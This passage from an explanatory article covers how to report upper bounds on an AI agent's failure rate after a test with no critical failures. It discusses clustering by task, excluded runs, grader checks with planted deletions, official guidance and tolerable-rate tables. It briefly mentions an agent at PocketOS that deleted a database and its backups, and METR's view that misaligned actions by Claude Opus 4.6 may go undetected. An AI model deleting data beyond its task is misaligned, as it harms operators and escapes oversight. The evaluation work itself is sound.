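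| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided |
| ICC and its source | 0.48, borrowed from a test of another agent |
| Bounds for last year's tickets | 0.30% with an ICC of 0, 3.7% with 0.48 and 7.2% with any ICC |

Most real tests exclude some runs. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) shows a good way to report them. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs, so the paper gives the affected results under three rules: leaving these runs out, counting them as safe, and counting them as successful attacks. If all three lead to the same conclusion, the exclusions don't affect it. With a zero count, the conclusions often differ, because counting even a few excluded runs as failures raises the upper bound several times over.

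Anthropic's developer guide recommends writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and the company can check its definition of a critical failure in the same way. The guide also warns that when no run passes a task, the task is probably broken. Similarly, a deletion may never appear because the test copy of the database doesn't allow one. The company can rule this out by having a script delete the database and checking that the data disappear and the grader records the deletion.

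The source of the ICC needs a separate entry because average scores don't reveal the ICC. In an example from NIST, language models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about logical arguments, but their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent for the tables. NIST's statistical models separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers. If developers publish both amounts of variation for ordinary successes, others can use the resulting ICC, although critical failures may cluster differently.

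### Current guidance

Official guidance covers parts of this list. The most recent, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, state what they leave out, consider whether they have enough test items, and record every change they make to the procedure.

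But the document does not cover interpreting results, testing agents, or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, all of which are involved in a report on an agent with no critical failures. It does note that many of its practices also apply to agents.

The network recommends that evaluators compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. When failures are rare, such a sample may not include any. A sample of the company's 1,000 runs would probably contain no deletions, so the company also needs to include planted deletions.

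In its February 2026 report, NIST asks evaluators to disclose their statistical model's assumptions and the population they mean. For a zero count, the most important assumption is the ICC. An earlier NIST draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers both agents and language models and has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments on that draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents. NIST (2026) later invited comments until 6 October on another draft, a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon.

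### The example written out

The company could report its result like this:

> The company ran the agent 25 times on each of 40 tasks, which it drew at random from last year's maintenance tickets. It excluded none of the 1,000 runs, and none ended in a critical failure, which it had defined before testing as deleting production data that the task did not tell the agent to delete. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 0.30% on average over these 40 tasks. For all of last year's tickets, the upper bound is between 0.3% and 7.2%, depending on how strongly failures cluster by task. It is about 3.7% if the intraclass correlation is 0.48, a value from a test of another agent. These figures assume that the grader recorded every deletion. It caught all 50 that the company planted, and allowing for the uncertainty in that check raises the 0.30% bound to 0.40% and the 7.2% bound to 9.5%.

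The bounds also assume that nothing outside the tasks, such as a temporary server setting, affected all the runs at once. A company with reason to doubt this should say so.

A shorter version such as "0% failure rate" leaves out the number of runs, which readers need. The company could have written the same thing after ten clean runs, for which the upper bound is 26% if the runs are independent.

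Reporting only "0 in 50,000 actions" leaves out that there were only 1,000 runs and 40 tasks. Readers who mistake the bound of 0.006% per action for a rate per run will expect at most six deletions in the next 100,000 runs. The bound per run allows up to 300, even if the new runs only repeat the same 40 tasks.

"Under 0.3%" is a correct upper bound for the average over the 40 tasks, which makes it the most tempting of the three. But because the population isn't stated, most readers will apply the figure to all of the agent's maintenance work, for which the bound could be as high as 7.2%. Without a confidence level, it also looks like a measured failure rate.

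### Is a wide range any use?

If a report gives only one figure from the range of 0.3% to 7.2%, a manager deciding whether to release the agent will be relying on someone else's assumption about clustering without knowing it. That is a reason to report the whole range, even though a single figure would look more decisive and the manager may object that the range is useless.

A report can avoid the range in other ways. CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates* explains that US health statisticians replace percentages they consider unreliable with an asterisk, but that gives the manager no estimate to use. A verbal judgement is more helpful. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it suspected that some similar behaviours had gone undetected. Such a judgement can draw on evidence that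 a count leaves out, but a manager can't compare it with a numerical limit.

A better solution is to set a tolerable failure rate before the test and check whether the bound is below it. In Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' method for dangerous-capability tests, the evaluator fixes the tolerable risk and the allowed error in advance, and a test that doesn't meet them may end as "unresolved". An unresolved result doesn't mean the agent is unsafe, because even an agent that never fails will get one if the test is too small.

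The costs can suggest the highest tolerable rate. Suppose each run saves the company 50 dollars of an engineer's time. If a deletion costs 5,000 dollars, the agent is no longer worthwhile if it deletes data in more than 1% of runs. A company that could not survive a deletion would have to set a much lower limit.

| Cost of a deletion (dollars) | Tolerable rate | These 40 tasks (0.30%) | Last year's tickets, ICC 0.48 (3.7%) | Last year's tickets, any ICC (7.2%) |
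|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1,000 | 5% | Pass | Pass | Unresolved |
| 5,000 | 1% | Pass | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

In the first and last rows, the whole range leads to the same answer, so the manager doesn't need to know the ICC. At a tolerable rate of 5%, the ICC does matter, but 19 more randomly drawn tasks without a failure would settle the question, because 59 tasks without a failure bring the worst-case bound below 5%. At 1%, the company could approve the agent for these 40 tasks only.

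The company has to choose the tolerable rate before it sees the results. Otherwise it might get a bound of 7.2% and then decide that 8% is tolerable. It can also fill in the table in advance, because the bounds after a clean record depend only on the design of the test and the assumed ICC. If a deletion would cost 50,000 dollars, the company could see before the first run that 1,000 clean runs would not be enough. It would need 75 runs of each task even for a bound that covers only these 40 tasks.

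Readers such as customers and insurers may tolerate different failure rates, and each can compare the same published bounds with their own limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that one clean record can support claims about many limits without increasing the total chance of error, provided the evaluator fixes the run counts in advance and makes no claim if any run fails.

When a result is unresolved, limiting the damage may be cheaper for the company than running more tests. A reliable backup that cut the cost of a deletion from $50,000 to $500 would move the company from the last row of the table to the first. The agent would have to have no access to that backup, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database.
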